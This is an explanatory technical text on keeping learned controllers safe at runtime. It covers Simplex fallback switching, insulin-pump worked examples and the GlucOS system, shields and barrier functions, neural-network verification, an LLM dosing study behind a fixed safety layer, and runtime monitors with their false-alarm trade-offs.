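The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the device safe. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the device takes action a in state s, and let β(s) be the fallback's action in state s. R is the largest set of safe states for which f(s, β(s)) is in R whenever s is in R. The switching rule selects the fallback whenever f(s, a) would lie outside R.

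If the device starts in R, it never reaches an unsafe state, because at each step either the learned controller's action leads to a state in R or the fallback acts and keeps the device in R. This proof holds regardless of how the learned controller works, so the controller can be a neural network of any size. It does require that f describes the device correctly and that the decision module has the correct current state.

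In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) work out the recoverable set for a small rover whose fallback starts by braking as hard as possible. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and can decelerate at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it stops within 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres. It must also stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus 0.01 metres to allow for objects that protrude between its sensor beams. At top speed, a state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The rover can travel 0.08 metres in one control step. If it is heading straight for an obstacle 0.45 metres away at top speed, it can still stop in time, but another step at that speed would bring it to 0.37 metres, so the fallback must take over immediately.

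Any delay in switching requires a larger margin. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with braking deceleration a and switching delay τ, needs a distance of vτ + v²/(2a) to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres, and a delay of half a second adds 15 metres. Phan and colleagues list several ways to allow for changes in the state during a time step. Engineers can shrink the recoverable set by the most the state could change in that time, or simulate the step. If the model is uncertain, they can compute every state the device might reach and switch if any of them lies outside the set.

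The device also needs a rule for when the fallback returns control. In the original design, the learned controller stayed off until a person re-enabled it. A device that returned control as soon as the state was recoverable might switch back and forth many times a minute. Phan and colleagues' rover waits until the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which the fallback takes over at top speed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum waiting time, so that the device settles under the fallback before the other controller resumes.

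Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. A fallback that shares memory with the learned component, or waits for that component to finish, may fail when the device needs it.

The fallback can keep the device running when it has no safe way to stop, as with an aircraft in flight. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. A second controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. According to Sha, the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the older laws can stabilise, so that the second controller can take over.

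### The margin in an insulin pump

A pump's fallback can withhold further insulin, but it cannot remove what is already under the skin. Suppose a user's glucose is 8 mmol/L (144 milligrams per decilitre), the lowest acceptable level is 4, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2. She also has 1.5 units still active from earlier doses, beyond her normal background supply. Those will lower her glucose by 3, to 5 mmol/L, which leaves only 1 mmol/L above the floor. The pump may therefore give at most half a unit more:

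(8 − 4)/2 − 1.5 = 0.5 units.

If the learned controller requests one unit of insulin and the pump delivers it, the patient's glucose will be on course for 3 mmol/L. The readings will look normal at first because insulin acts slowly. If the decision module waits until glucose approaches the floor of 4 mmol/L before stopping the pump, the insulin already delivered will still take her below it. The pump therefore has to refuse the dose while glucose is still 8 mmol/L. Its recoverable set consists of the states in which glucose minus twice the active insulin is at least 4.

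Errors in the inputs can change the result. If the sensor reads 1 mmol/L too high, her true glucose is 7 and the pump should give no more insulin. If exercise increases the effect of insulin to 3 mmol/L per unit, the 1.5 units already active will take her from 8 to 3.5, so she is outside the recoverable set before the learned controller proposes anything. A cautious designer would use the lowest plausible glucose and the strongest plausible effect of insulin, but the user would then spend more time with high glucose.

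Phan and colleagues tested the Simplex arrangement in a simulated artificial pancreas (a closed-loop pump). The fallback stopped insulin delivery, and a state counted as recoverable if glucose would then stay above 4 mmol/L. They deliberately under-trained the neural controller so that it would propose dangerous doses. Whenever the fallback was in control, they continued the training, penalising doses that would lead to an unrecoverable state. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated trajectories and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they ran the original and retrained networks from the same 1,000 random starting states, the original reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

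These figures come from a model in which the controllers had access to the patient's full state, including quantities that no pump can measure. The decision module also predicted glucose by simulation, so its predictions were much more accurate than they would be for a real patient. The experiment is good evidence that the switching logic works when the model is accurate. Because the proof does not depend on the network, engineers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof, as long as they don't change the fallback or decision module.

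### GlucOS

Venugopalan and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built GlucOS, a system that doses a real person. It runs on a phone and uses a commercial glucose sensor and pump. They wanted the user to stay safe even if an attacker had written the learned model, so they assumed that the model might output any dose.

Every five minutes, GlucOS calculates two insulin delivery rates, one from a neural network that predicts meals and doses in advance and one from a simple model that uses only current glucose and the insulin already delivered. Over a long enough period, all correct dosing methods should deliver about the same total, because the body's need for insulin determines it, so they differ mainly in timing. GlucOS therefore adds up how far the network's rate has departed from the simple model's over the past three hours. The pump follows the network while the accumulated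 difference is within a limit. Beyond that limit, GlucOS restricts the dose to a permitted range around the simple model's rate.

The network may deliver up to three hours' worth of background insulin in advance. If the predicted meal never comes, the glucose the body releases over the next three hours should use up the excess. For someone who needs one unit an hour, the limit is three units, six times the half unit allowed in the worked example. The limit reduces the harm a bad network can do but does not guarantee that glucose stays above a set minimum, and the designers acknowledge that a wrong prediction could still cause low glucose.

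A second check sits between the pump and its driver, the roughly 14,500 lines of code that translate doses into pump commands. A driver that sent a three-unit command twice would deliver six units. GlucOS compares each outgoing message with the dose it ordered. If they do not match, it blocks the message and returns control to the user. If the driver fails to pass on an order to cancel a dose, GlucOS sends the cancellation itself.

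The third check compares the change in the user's glucose with the calculated change. Glucose may fall faster than expected during exercise, or if the pump's tube has entered a vein. For small differences, GlucOS raises the target glucose by up to 10 milligrams per decilitre. If glucose is falling at least 30 milligrams per decilitre per hour faster than calculated, GlucOS stops insulin delivery. If that continues for more than two hours, it alerts the user, who must then dose by hand.

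GlucOS also warns the user before glucose gets low, by fitting a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and extending it by 15 minutes. The warnings originally came from a separate app that needed an internet connection. The designers moved them into the core program after one participant lost the connection while canoeing.

Venugopalan and colleagues used a program-proving language, Dafny, to verify the key functions. This was practical partly because they had reduced the central dosing function to 25 lines, compared with 1,192 lines and 90 branches for its equivalent in an existing open-source system. The work uncovered nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings, which interacted with the algorithms in subtle ways. The designers translated the code between Dafny and the phone's language by hand and used tests to compare the versions, so the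 proof does not rule out translation mistakes.

They then tested the dosing limit on 21 simulated patients. The table shows the share of time that the patients' glucose was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70 per cent.

| Simulated patients | Simple model alone | Network without limit | Network with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
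| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

When the researchers multiplied the network's doses by ten, average time in range without the limit fell from 88 per cent to zero, and the simulated patients had low glucose the whole time. With the limit, time in range was 78 per cent. The limit reduced the network's benefit only slightly for adults and children, but it removed nearly all of it for adolescents.

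Seven people with diabetes used parts of GlucOS, but it dosed only one of them. The other six used just the warnings, for two months. Their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent, and all six improved. The study had no control group, so part of the change may have come from participants paying more attention to their glucose during the study.

The seventh person had used the full system with the simple model for about two months before he switched to the network. In the one week of network data that Venugopalan and colleagues report, his time in range rose from 96.3 to 97.2 per cent, and his time with low glucose fell from 0.67 per cent to zero. The two models gave the same command 33 per cent of the time. The pump followed the network in another 40 per cent of cases and the simple model in the remaining 27 per cent.

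For 9 per cent of a later 90-day period, his glucose fell faster than the body check allowed. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so GlucOS never had to return control of dosing to him for this reason. He and the researchers reviewed one week and attributed all five episodes of 30 minutes or more to exercise.

These results show that a phone can run the design and that one person could use it in daily life for a week, but they establish very little about rare failures. By the rule of three, a week without a dangerous failure rules out only rates above about one failure every 56 hours. The user was also doing very well before the change, and his results cannot show how the design would work for children, pregnant women or people who often forget to report meals. Clinical trials of neural-network pumps can provide better evidence about ordinary use.

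### Shields and control barrier functions

Simplex takes control away from the learned component for a while. Two related designs leave it in control and correct individual actions.

A shield starts from a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, never or eventually. For a pump, the rule might be "never deliver extra insulin within 30 minutes of a low reading". Software uses a model of the device to compute in advance which actions could lead to a violation from each state. During operation, the shield replaces any such action with a permitted one. The method requires a finite number of states and actions, as Phan and colleagues note, so a pump designer would have to divide continuous quantities into bands. Using 40 bands for glucose, 40 for active insulin and 20 for the trend gives 32,000 states. That number is manageable, but each further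 quantity multiplies it, and the shield must assume the worst value within each band.

A control barrier function works directly with continuous quantities. The designer chooses a function h of the device's state that is zero or positive where the device may be and negative elsewhere. The filter accepts an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If h is not negative at the start, it never becomes negative. When an action fails the test, the filter substitutes the closest one that passes.

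In the insulin example, h could be glucose minus twice the active insulin minus 4, which gives 8 − 3 − 4 = 1. With γ = 1, the filter allows half a unit, as before. With γ = 0.5, it allows a quarter of a unit, because each step may use up at most half the remaining margin. Setting h to glucose minus 4 would be dangerous, because a dose given now hardly changes the next reading and the filter would allow almost any dose.

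The guarantee holds only if, in every permitted state, at least one available action satisfies the inequality. For an insulin pump, that action may have to be a zero dose, and even this is not enough if exercise suddenly makes the active insulin stronger. The filter also needs the current state and a model that predicts the next one within stated error limits. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) object in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that barrier functions for insulin depend heavily on accurate models of individual patients, which are hard to obtain. In their simulation, a conventional controller with a barrier-function layer kept glucose in range only 96.9 per cent of the time, even with the right parameters. The rest of the time, glucose was too high after unannounced meals.

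*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) favours Simplex for small real-time computers. Filters can make commands alternate rapidly, known as chattering, and computing reachable states during operation takes processor time. Designs that blend the commands of two controllers are hard to certify. A weakness of Simplex is that safe switching depends on how well the designers can describe the states from which the system can recover.

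Training a network behind a filter can also leave it dependent on the filter. In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one during training, and some controllers learned from the replacements. When these controllers were tested without the filter, all 1,000 runs ended in an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. Controllers trained with penalties for such actions completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps. A designer who wants both a good network and a working filter should therefore train the network on its rejected actions.

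### Proof about the network itself

Engineers can also prove properties of the learned component. A proof holds for every input in a stated range, including infinitely many that nobody tested.

A well-known early example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Each takes quantities such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One was that a network does not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. (Reluplex takes its name from a method for solving linear equations and inequalities, which has no connection with the Simplex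 architecture.)

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). For any given combination of on and off units, the network reduces to linear formulas that are easy to check, but 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoided checking most of them by considering a unit's two cases separately only when the proof required it.

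Many current verifiers first calculate rough limits on the output and then split the problem where those limits are too loose. Suppose a tiny network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, and must never output more than 1.5. Each term can reach 1, so the rough upper limit is 2 and the proof fails. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one of the terms is always zero in each half, so the output cannot exceed 1 and the proof succeeds.

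*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between such tools. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The organisers set 16 regular and 9 extended groups of problems, which still included ACAS Xu. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and supports image-processing networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models. A team earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers usually did not know the right answer in advance, so if tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to supply an input that produced it. This settles disputes fairly, but it cannot expose a false proof if no other tool finds a counterexample.

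Despite this progress, Kaulen and colleagues call neural-network verification an open problem. Zheng and colleagues consider the methods practical for networks of the size commonly used in control and perception. They cite a proof about an emergency braking system that combined a neural controller with a model of the car. For very large general-purpose models, they recommend verifying the interfaces and rules around the model instead.

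A glucose predictor with a few dozen inputs would probably be small enough to verify. Its developers could try to prove that when the last three readings are below 5 mmol/L and falling, and at least one unit of insulin is active, the network never predicts a rise within half an hour. If the proof fails, the verification tool may return a set of inputs for which the network breaks this rule, and the developers can use it for retraining.

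### Where a proof stops short of the device

The pump developers can write that rule because their inputs have clear meanings. Nobody can write one for a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so verifiers of camera networks often prove a more limited property called local robustness. They take one image and prove that changing each pixel by less than a chosen amount cannot alter the network's answer. The proof does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not cover a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume, whose image may differ from every test image by far more than that amount.

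Rounding creates another gap, because many proofs treat the network's numbers as exact while the device works with rounded ones. A proof on exact numbers still applies if it leaves a margin at least as large as the greatest possible rounding error. For example, if a verifier shows that a normalised output never exceeds 0.95 and the limit is 1, the converted network stays within the limit as long as its output differs by no more than 0.05. Engineers have to prove that maximum difference too, because measurements like those in the motor trial could miss an input that produces a larger one. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2025 competition, accounts for floating-point rounding. Verifying the converted network directly also helps if the tool models the chip's arithmetic correctly.

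The model of the physical world can also be wrong. Singh and colleagues prove that their insulin controller, which contains no neural network, keeps glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The proof assumes that the patient's parameters lie within known ranges, that meals raise glucose no faster than a stated rate, and that errors in estimating the patient's state stay within limits. It also requires the body to clear insulin fast enough once the pump stops, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. This last requirement is the margin from the worked example, written as an inequality.

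In simulations with the three-variable model used for the proof, glucose stayed in range 100 per cent of the time, including in 300 runs with varied patients, meals or both. The researchers then tested the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables and six virtual patients. With three meals a day, time in range fell to 93.4 per cent. Glucose was too high for the other 6.6 per cent and never fell below 70. This result is clinically good, and it does not contradict the theorem, because the detailed simulator does not follow the equations in the proof. But the guarantee of 100 per cent did not carry over to the second model, and a human body differs from both models.

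### Language models behind a fixed safety layer

Some developers now use large language models as the learned controller. Nobody can fully verify such a model, so the safety argument depends almost entirely on the system around it. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes LLM-T1D, which writes the user's recent glucose, meals and insulin into a prompt. An eight-billion-parameter language model then returns a dose and an explanation. Sarkar trained the model to imitate a neural controller that had learned by trial and error in simulation.

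The language model cannot command the pump directly. A fixed program extracts the dose and reduces it if the total active insulin would exceed the patient's limit. It blocks all insulin beyond the background rate if glucose is near or below 100 milligrams per decilitre and falling by more than 2 per minute. Another check looks for contradictions, such as a large dose alongside the words "glucose is falling rapidly". If it finds one, the pump returns to a preset background rate and alerts the user.

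Sarkar tested the system on ten adult and ten adolescent virtual patients, without announcing meals. The baseline was a conventional treatment with announced meals and realistic counting errors. A failure means glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 milligrams per decilitre.

| | Adults: time in range | Adults: failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
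| Conventional treatment, meals announced | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Original neural controller | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Better of the two language models | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

The language model did better than the controller it imitated, but its failure rate in adults was more than four times that of conventional treatment. The safety layer did not prevent every extreme outcome, possibly in part because a fixed limit on active insulin ignores current glucose. Three units of active insulin may be reasonable at a glucose level of 12 mmol/L and dangerous at 7. The layer also does not guard against too little insulin, which could account for some of the failures. Sarkar reports no results without the layer, so its contribution is unknown.

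This is weak evidence even for a simulation. A note under the results describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", and it is not clear exactly how Sarkar produced them. She presents the work as a pre-clinical study and expects any real device to use a much smaller model. The explanations may help users, and evaluators judged over 90 per cent of them consistent with the sensor data. But a fluent explanation does not show that a dose is safe, and Sarkar does not claim that it does.

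### Lost performance and shared sensors

A common objection to these designs is that the protection cancels the benefit of the learned component, and for the simulated adolescents in GlucOS it nearly did. How much benefit is lost depends largely on the fallback. A car with better brakes has a larger recoverable set, so its learned controller can drive closer to obstacles before the fallback intervenes. In Phan and colleagues' rover experiment, the fallback took over in only 456 of 10,000 trajectories. A good fallback also limits the loss when it takes over. The simple GlucOS model alone kept simulated patients' glucose in range about 82 per cent of the time, well above the recommended 70 per cent. Engineers may therefore gain more by improving the fallback than by loosening the switching rule. Lost performance can also harm users, as when a pump withholds insulin too readily and causes high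 glucose.

A harder objection to answer is that the learned controller, the fallback and the decision module may all rely on the same faulty sensor. Suppose the sensor in the worked example shows 8 mmol/L when the true level is 5. The 1.5 active units are already bringing that level down to 2, yet the rule permits another half unit. All three components work as designed, but the proof fails because it starts from an incorrect glucose level.

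GlucOS might not catch this error. Its threat model excludes tampered sensors, and its proofs rely on the manufacturer's limits for sensor error. The body check compares changes in glucose with expected changes. It might detect a sensor that drifts quickly, but a sensor that always reads 3 mmol/L too high passes because the changes it reports are still correct.

A second controller from a different team does not protect against a faulty sensor if both controllers read that sensor. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) notes that nuclear plants use differently designed systems as the established defence against faults shared by identical software. It also rejects a model's own confidence as an independent check, because that confidence shares the model's blind spots. In a pump, the inputs need to differ too. The user can check glucose with a finger-prick test, or the pump can have a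 second sensor that works on a different principle. Statistical monitors that flag abnormal readings may also catch some faults.

Another protection is a limit that does not depend on the glucose reading. If the pump never allows more than two active units beyond the background supply, and each unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, those units can lower it by at most 4 mmol/L, whatever the sensor shows. That would protect someone who starts at 8 mmol/L, but someone who starts at 6 could still fall to 2. A lower limit would protect that person too, but the pump could not then deliver enough insulin to cover a large meal. Investigators have also found accidents in which a protective system acted on a false reading and caused the harm itself, so the choice of fallback matters here too.

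## Experiments with runtime monitors

A pump can switch to its fallback controller in response to a bad dose only if it can detect that the dose is bad. For a neural network that processes camera images, nobody can list in advance the pixel patterns that lead to wrong answers, so designers often add a runtime monitor to detect errors during operation. The monitor has to work without the correct answer, because a device that already had it would not need the learned component.

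### What a monitor can observe

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, survey the methods. Some are part of the learned component, as when engineers train a network to report its own uncertainty or to decline to answer. Others are separate, which lets a safety team develop them later without retraining the network. A monitor can draw on several kinds of information:

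- The input. Software compares each new input with the training data before the network processes it. This works for any network, but for the same reason it cannot take account of a particular network's weaknesses.
- The network's internal activity. Software records the values inside the network during training and looks for unusual patterns in use. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on which layer of the network to watch.
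- The output and its stated uncertainty. Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, but the score is often high when the answer is wrong. A costlier method repeats the calculation with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers vary.
- Physical plausibility. Glucose cannot fall by 6 mmol/L in five minutes, and a runway cannot jump across the picture between two frames. The body check in GlucOS belongs here. Engineers must design such checks anew for each application, and Ferreira and colleagues suspect that they raise more false alarms.

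The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes a network's input, its output and its "situation representation", or internal picture of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check on that internal picture. The system discards an estimate if the features the network normally bases it on are missing, even when the image looks normal and the output has high confidence.

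It is not clear which of these approaches works best. Experiments use different measures, and their results often conflict. When Ferreira and others retested several published methods, they got unsatisfactory results despite the good figures in the original papers.

### Three questions that are easily confused

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups monitors by whether they try to detect inputs outside the operating domain, inputs unlike the training data, or inputs the model gets wrong. An input can fall into any one of these categories without falling into the others.

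| Situation for the pump | Outside the operating domain? | Unlike the training data? | Prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is pregnant, but the prediction is accurate | Yes | Yes | No |
| A marathon runner's glucose falls faster than predicted | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user starts an unusual diet, and the prediction is accurate | No | Yes | No |
| The predictor misjudges an ordinary lunch | No | No | Yes |

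Many researchers work on detecting inputs unlike the training data as a way to detect errors. This is a rough substitute, because a system can handle unfamiliar inputs without failing. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) gives the example of a simulated cart that balances a pole. Even a very simple neural controller avoided failure after the cart's surroundings changed.

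Errors also do not always cause harm. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on a car's obstacle detector, whose mistakes were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances. They suggest that designers use the hazard analysis to find the states where errors are dangerous and build monitors for them. For the pump, a prediction that is 2 mmol/L too high matters much more at a glucose level of 5 mmol/L than at 12.

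### A comparison on runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little. By this fairly strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

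The operating-domain monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from other sensors. It rejected an image if the aircraft was outside a defined approach path, for example more than three nautical miles from the runway or rolled by more than 10 degrees.

The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. The researchers had fitted a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images. The monitor rejected an image if any property fell in the extreme tail of its distribution, such as the outermost 1 per cent.

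The model-error monitor used the values in the network's last layer before the output. The researchers collected these values for correct detections in training, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of each value within each group. In use, the monitor rejected a detection whose values did not fit within the ranges of any group.

The last column below follows from the other figures, which are percentages of all test images.

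| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Model error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half the errors, and Dario and colleagues stress that they complement each other. But they also rejected 39 per cent of the system's correct results, and the error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. A monitor that rejected images at random would find errors in about 20 per cent of those it rejected, and the first two monitors did barely better on this set of images. An operating-domain monitor has a purpose apart from predicting errors, since it enforces the conditions for which the maker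 claims safety. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

A second experiment used test images damaged by blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. The unfamiliar-input monitor did much better than before. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of images, and this monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. The model-error monitor caught errors on only 4.7 per cent of all images. Under medium frosted blur, which imitates frosted glass, the network was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images, and the unfamiliar-input monitor caught errors on 6.0 per cent of all images, possibly because such blur changes the four measured properties very little.

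### SafeML and statistical distance

SafeML, introduced by Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues, compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that reads traffic signs for a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles. It measures the difference between the distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the values in one would have to move to match the other.

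For two equally large samples of a single quantity, the distance is the average absolute difference between their values when both are sorted and paired in order. Suppose four glucose readings from the training data are 5, 6, 7 and 8 mmol/L, and four recent ones are 6, 7, 9 and 12 mmol/L. The differences are 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the distance is 2 mmol/L.

To judge whether 2 is large, the software draws many random samples from the training data and measures how far each is from the whole. If only 4 in 1,000 are at least as far away as the recent readings, the p-value is 0.004. Arshadizadeh and colleagues calculate a p-value for the red, green and blue channels of an image, and flag the image as unreliable if any of the three is 0.01 or less. Because any one channel can trigger the flag, between 1 and 3 per cent of familiar images will cause a false alarm. A flag contributes to a wider calculation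 that also uses speed, distance and sensor quality, and can make the vehicle fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

SafeML is easy to add to an existing device because it does not need the right answers or access to the neural network, but using it in a pump would raise some difficulties. One reading has no distribution, so the pump would have to collect perhaps two hours of readings before each comparison. Successive readings are also similar, so the random samples would have to be whole two-hour periods, or almost every period would look abnormal. A distribution also leaves out the order of the readings. Glucose that falls from 8 to 5 has the same distribution as glucose that rises from 5 to 8, but the first may call for stopping insulin and the second for giving more.

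### Monitors trained on degraded data

Engineers can also train a second network to recognise conditions in which the first does badly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98 per cent accuracy on clean images:

1. They chose two likely causes of trouble, haze and blur, and wrote formulas to imitate them. For haze, each pixel x becomes (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the colour of the haze and ε its strength.
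2. They applied all 25 combinations of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images, which gave 102,750 degraded images.
3. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each combination.
4. They labelled the combinations by accuracy: normal driving at 70 per cent or more (15 combinations), reduced speed between 40 and 70 per cent (7), and an end to self-driving below 40 per cent (3).
5. They trained the monitor to predict the label from a single image, using 80 per cent of the images and keeping the rest for testing.

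The monitor labelled 92 per cent of images correctly, well above the 60 per cent it would have scored by always choosing "normal", but the test design makes the figure look better than it is. The researchers shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both. Dario and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping all images of each runway in the same set. The test images also contained only haze and blur, the two effects the monitor had learned.

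The labels describe conditions rather than individual mistakes. In a combination where the network is 75 per cent accurate, the right label is "normal" even for the quarter of signs it misreads. Such a monitor could signal a car to slow down in fog, but it is not designed to detect that the network has mistaken a particular 30 sign for an 80. Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a first demonstration and plan more realistic tests.

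### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

To give a glucose predictor ranges that contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, engineers could apply conformal prediction in three steps:

1. Take 999 predictions on data that played no part in training, and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors and take the 950th smallest, say 1.8 mmol/L.
3. In use, add and subtract 1.8 mmol/L from each prediction.

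If the predictor then gives 5.5 mmol/L, the range extends down to 3.7, and a pump with a floor of 4 would withhold insulin. For n recorded errors and a permitted miss rate α, the general rule is to take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The guarantee requires the new error to be exchangeable with the 999 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank by size, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 950 smallest. This holds even for a bad network, although its ranges will be very wide.

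Exchangeability is a strong requirement for a device that runs continuously. Errors from one user tend to cluster, and a new sensor or a change of season can make all of them larger. The guarantee also holds only on average. If exercise takes up 1 per cent of the time, the range could be wrong throughout every exercise session and still be right 95 per cent of the time overall. Even when the guarantee holds, a 5 per cent error rate on 288 predictions a day means about 14 misses.

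The same idea can help detect when conditions have changed. Each new input gets a p-value, the share of reference examples that are at least as unusual. While inputs remain exchangeable with the reference data, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* combines many of them into a single number that grows when small p-values accumulate. In a simple version, the number starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.5/√p for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so four values of 0.01 in a row take it from 1 to 625. If the p-values are independent and conditions have not changed, the chance that the number ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur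 and colleagues, 2024) also uses conformal prediction to detect shifts in autonomous driving.

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor with good detection and false-alarm rates can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a pump makes 288 decisions a day, one in 10,000 is hazardous, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of those while raising a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. A hazardous decision then occurs about every 35 days. The monitor raises

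288 × 0.0001 × 0.95 ≈ 0.027 true alarms a day and

288 × 0.9999 × 0.01 ≈ 2.88 false ones.

The user gets about three alarms a day, and 0.9 per cent of them are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is dq/(dq + f(1 − q)), where q is the share of hazardous decisions, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When hazards are rare, f must be about as small as q for half the alarms to be real.

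Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. The table shows this trade-off for one such monitor, assuming that its scores for harmless and hazardous decisions follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hazards missed per year |
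|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.6% | 29 a day | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 95% | 3 a day | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 2 a week | 7.5% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 10 a year | 37% | 4 |

No threshold gives this monitor both few false alarms and few missed hazards, yet it has an excellent area under the curve (AUC) of 99.7 per cent. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Research papers often report AUC, but it does not account for how rare hazards are.

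The best threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed hazard. If missing a hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as switching to the fallback unnecessarily, the pump should switch whenever the probability of a hazard is above about one in 1,000. An alarm that is real 0.9 per cent of the time is then well worth acting on, provided the pump can respond quietly. An alarm that wakes the user three times a night does much more harm, partly because people start to ignore frequent alarms.

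Designers can also have the pump act only after two alarms in a row. If the two alarms are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1 to 0.01 per cent, while detection falls only to 90 per cent. A stricter threshold with the same false-alarm rate gives only 60 per cent detection. But false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as pressure on the sensor when the user sleeps on it. If half of them recur at the next reading, the rate falls only to 0.5 per cent. Waiting for the second reading also delays the pump's response by five minutes.

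### Detection deadlines

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for the response to take effect before harm occurs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and similar machines, warns that monitoring gives limited protection when it detects deviations too late.

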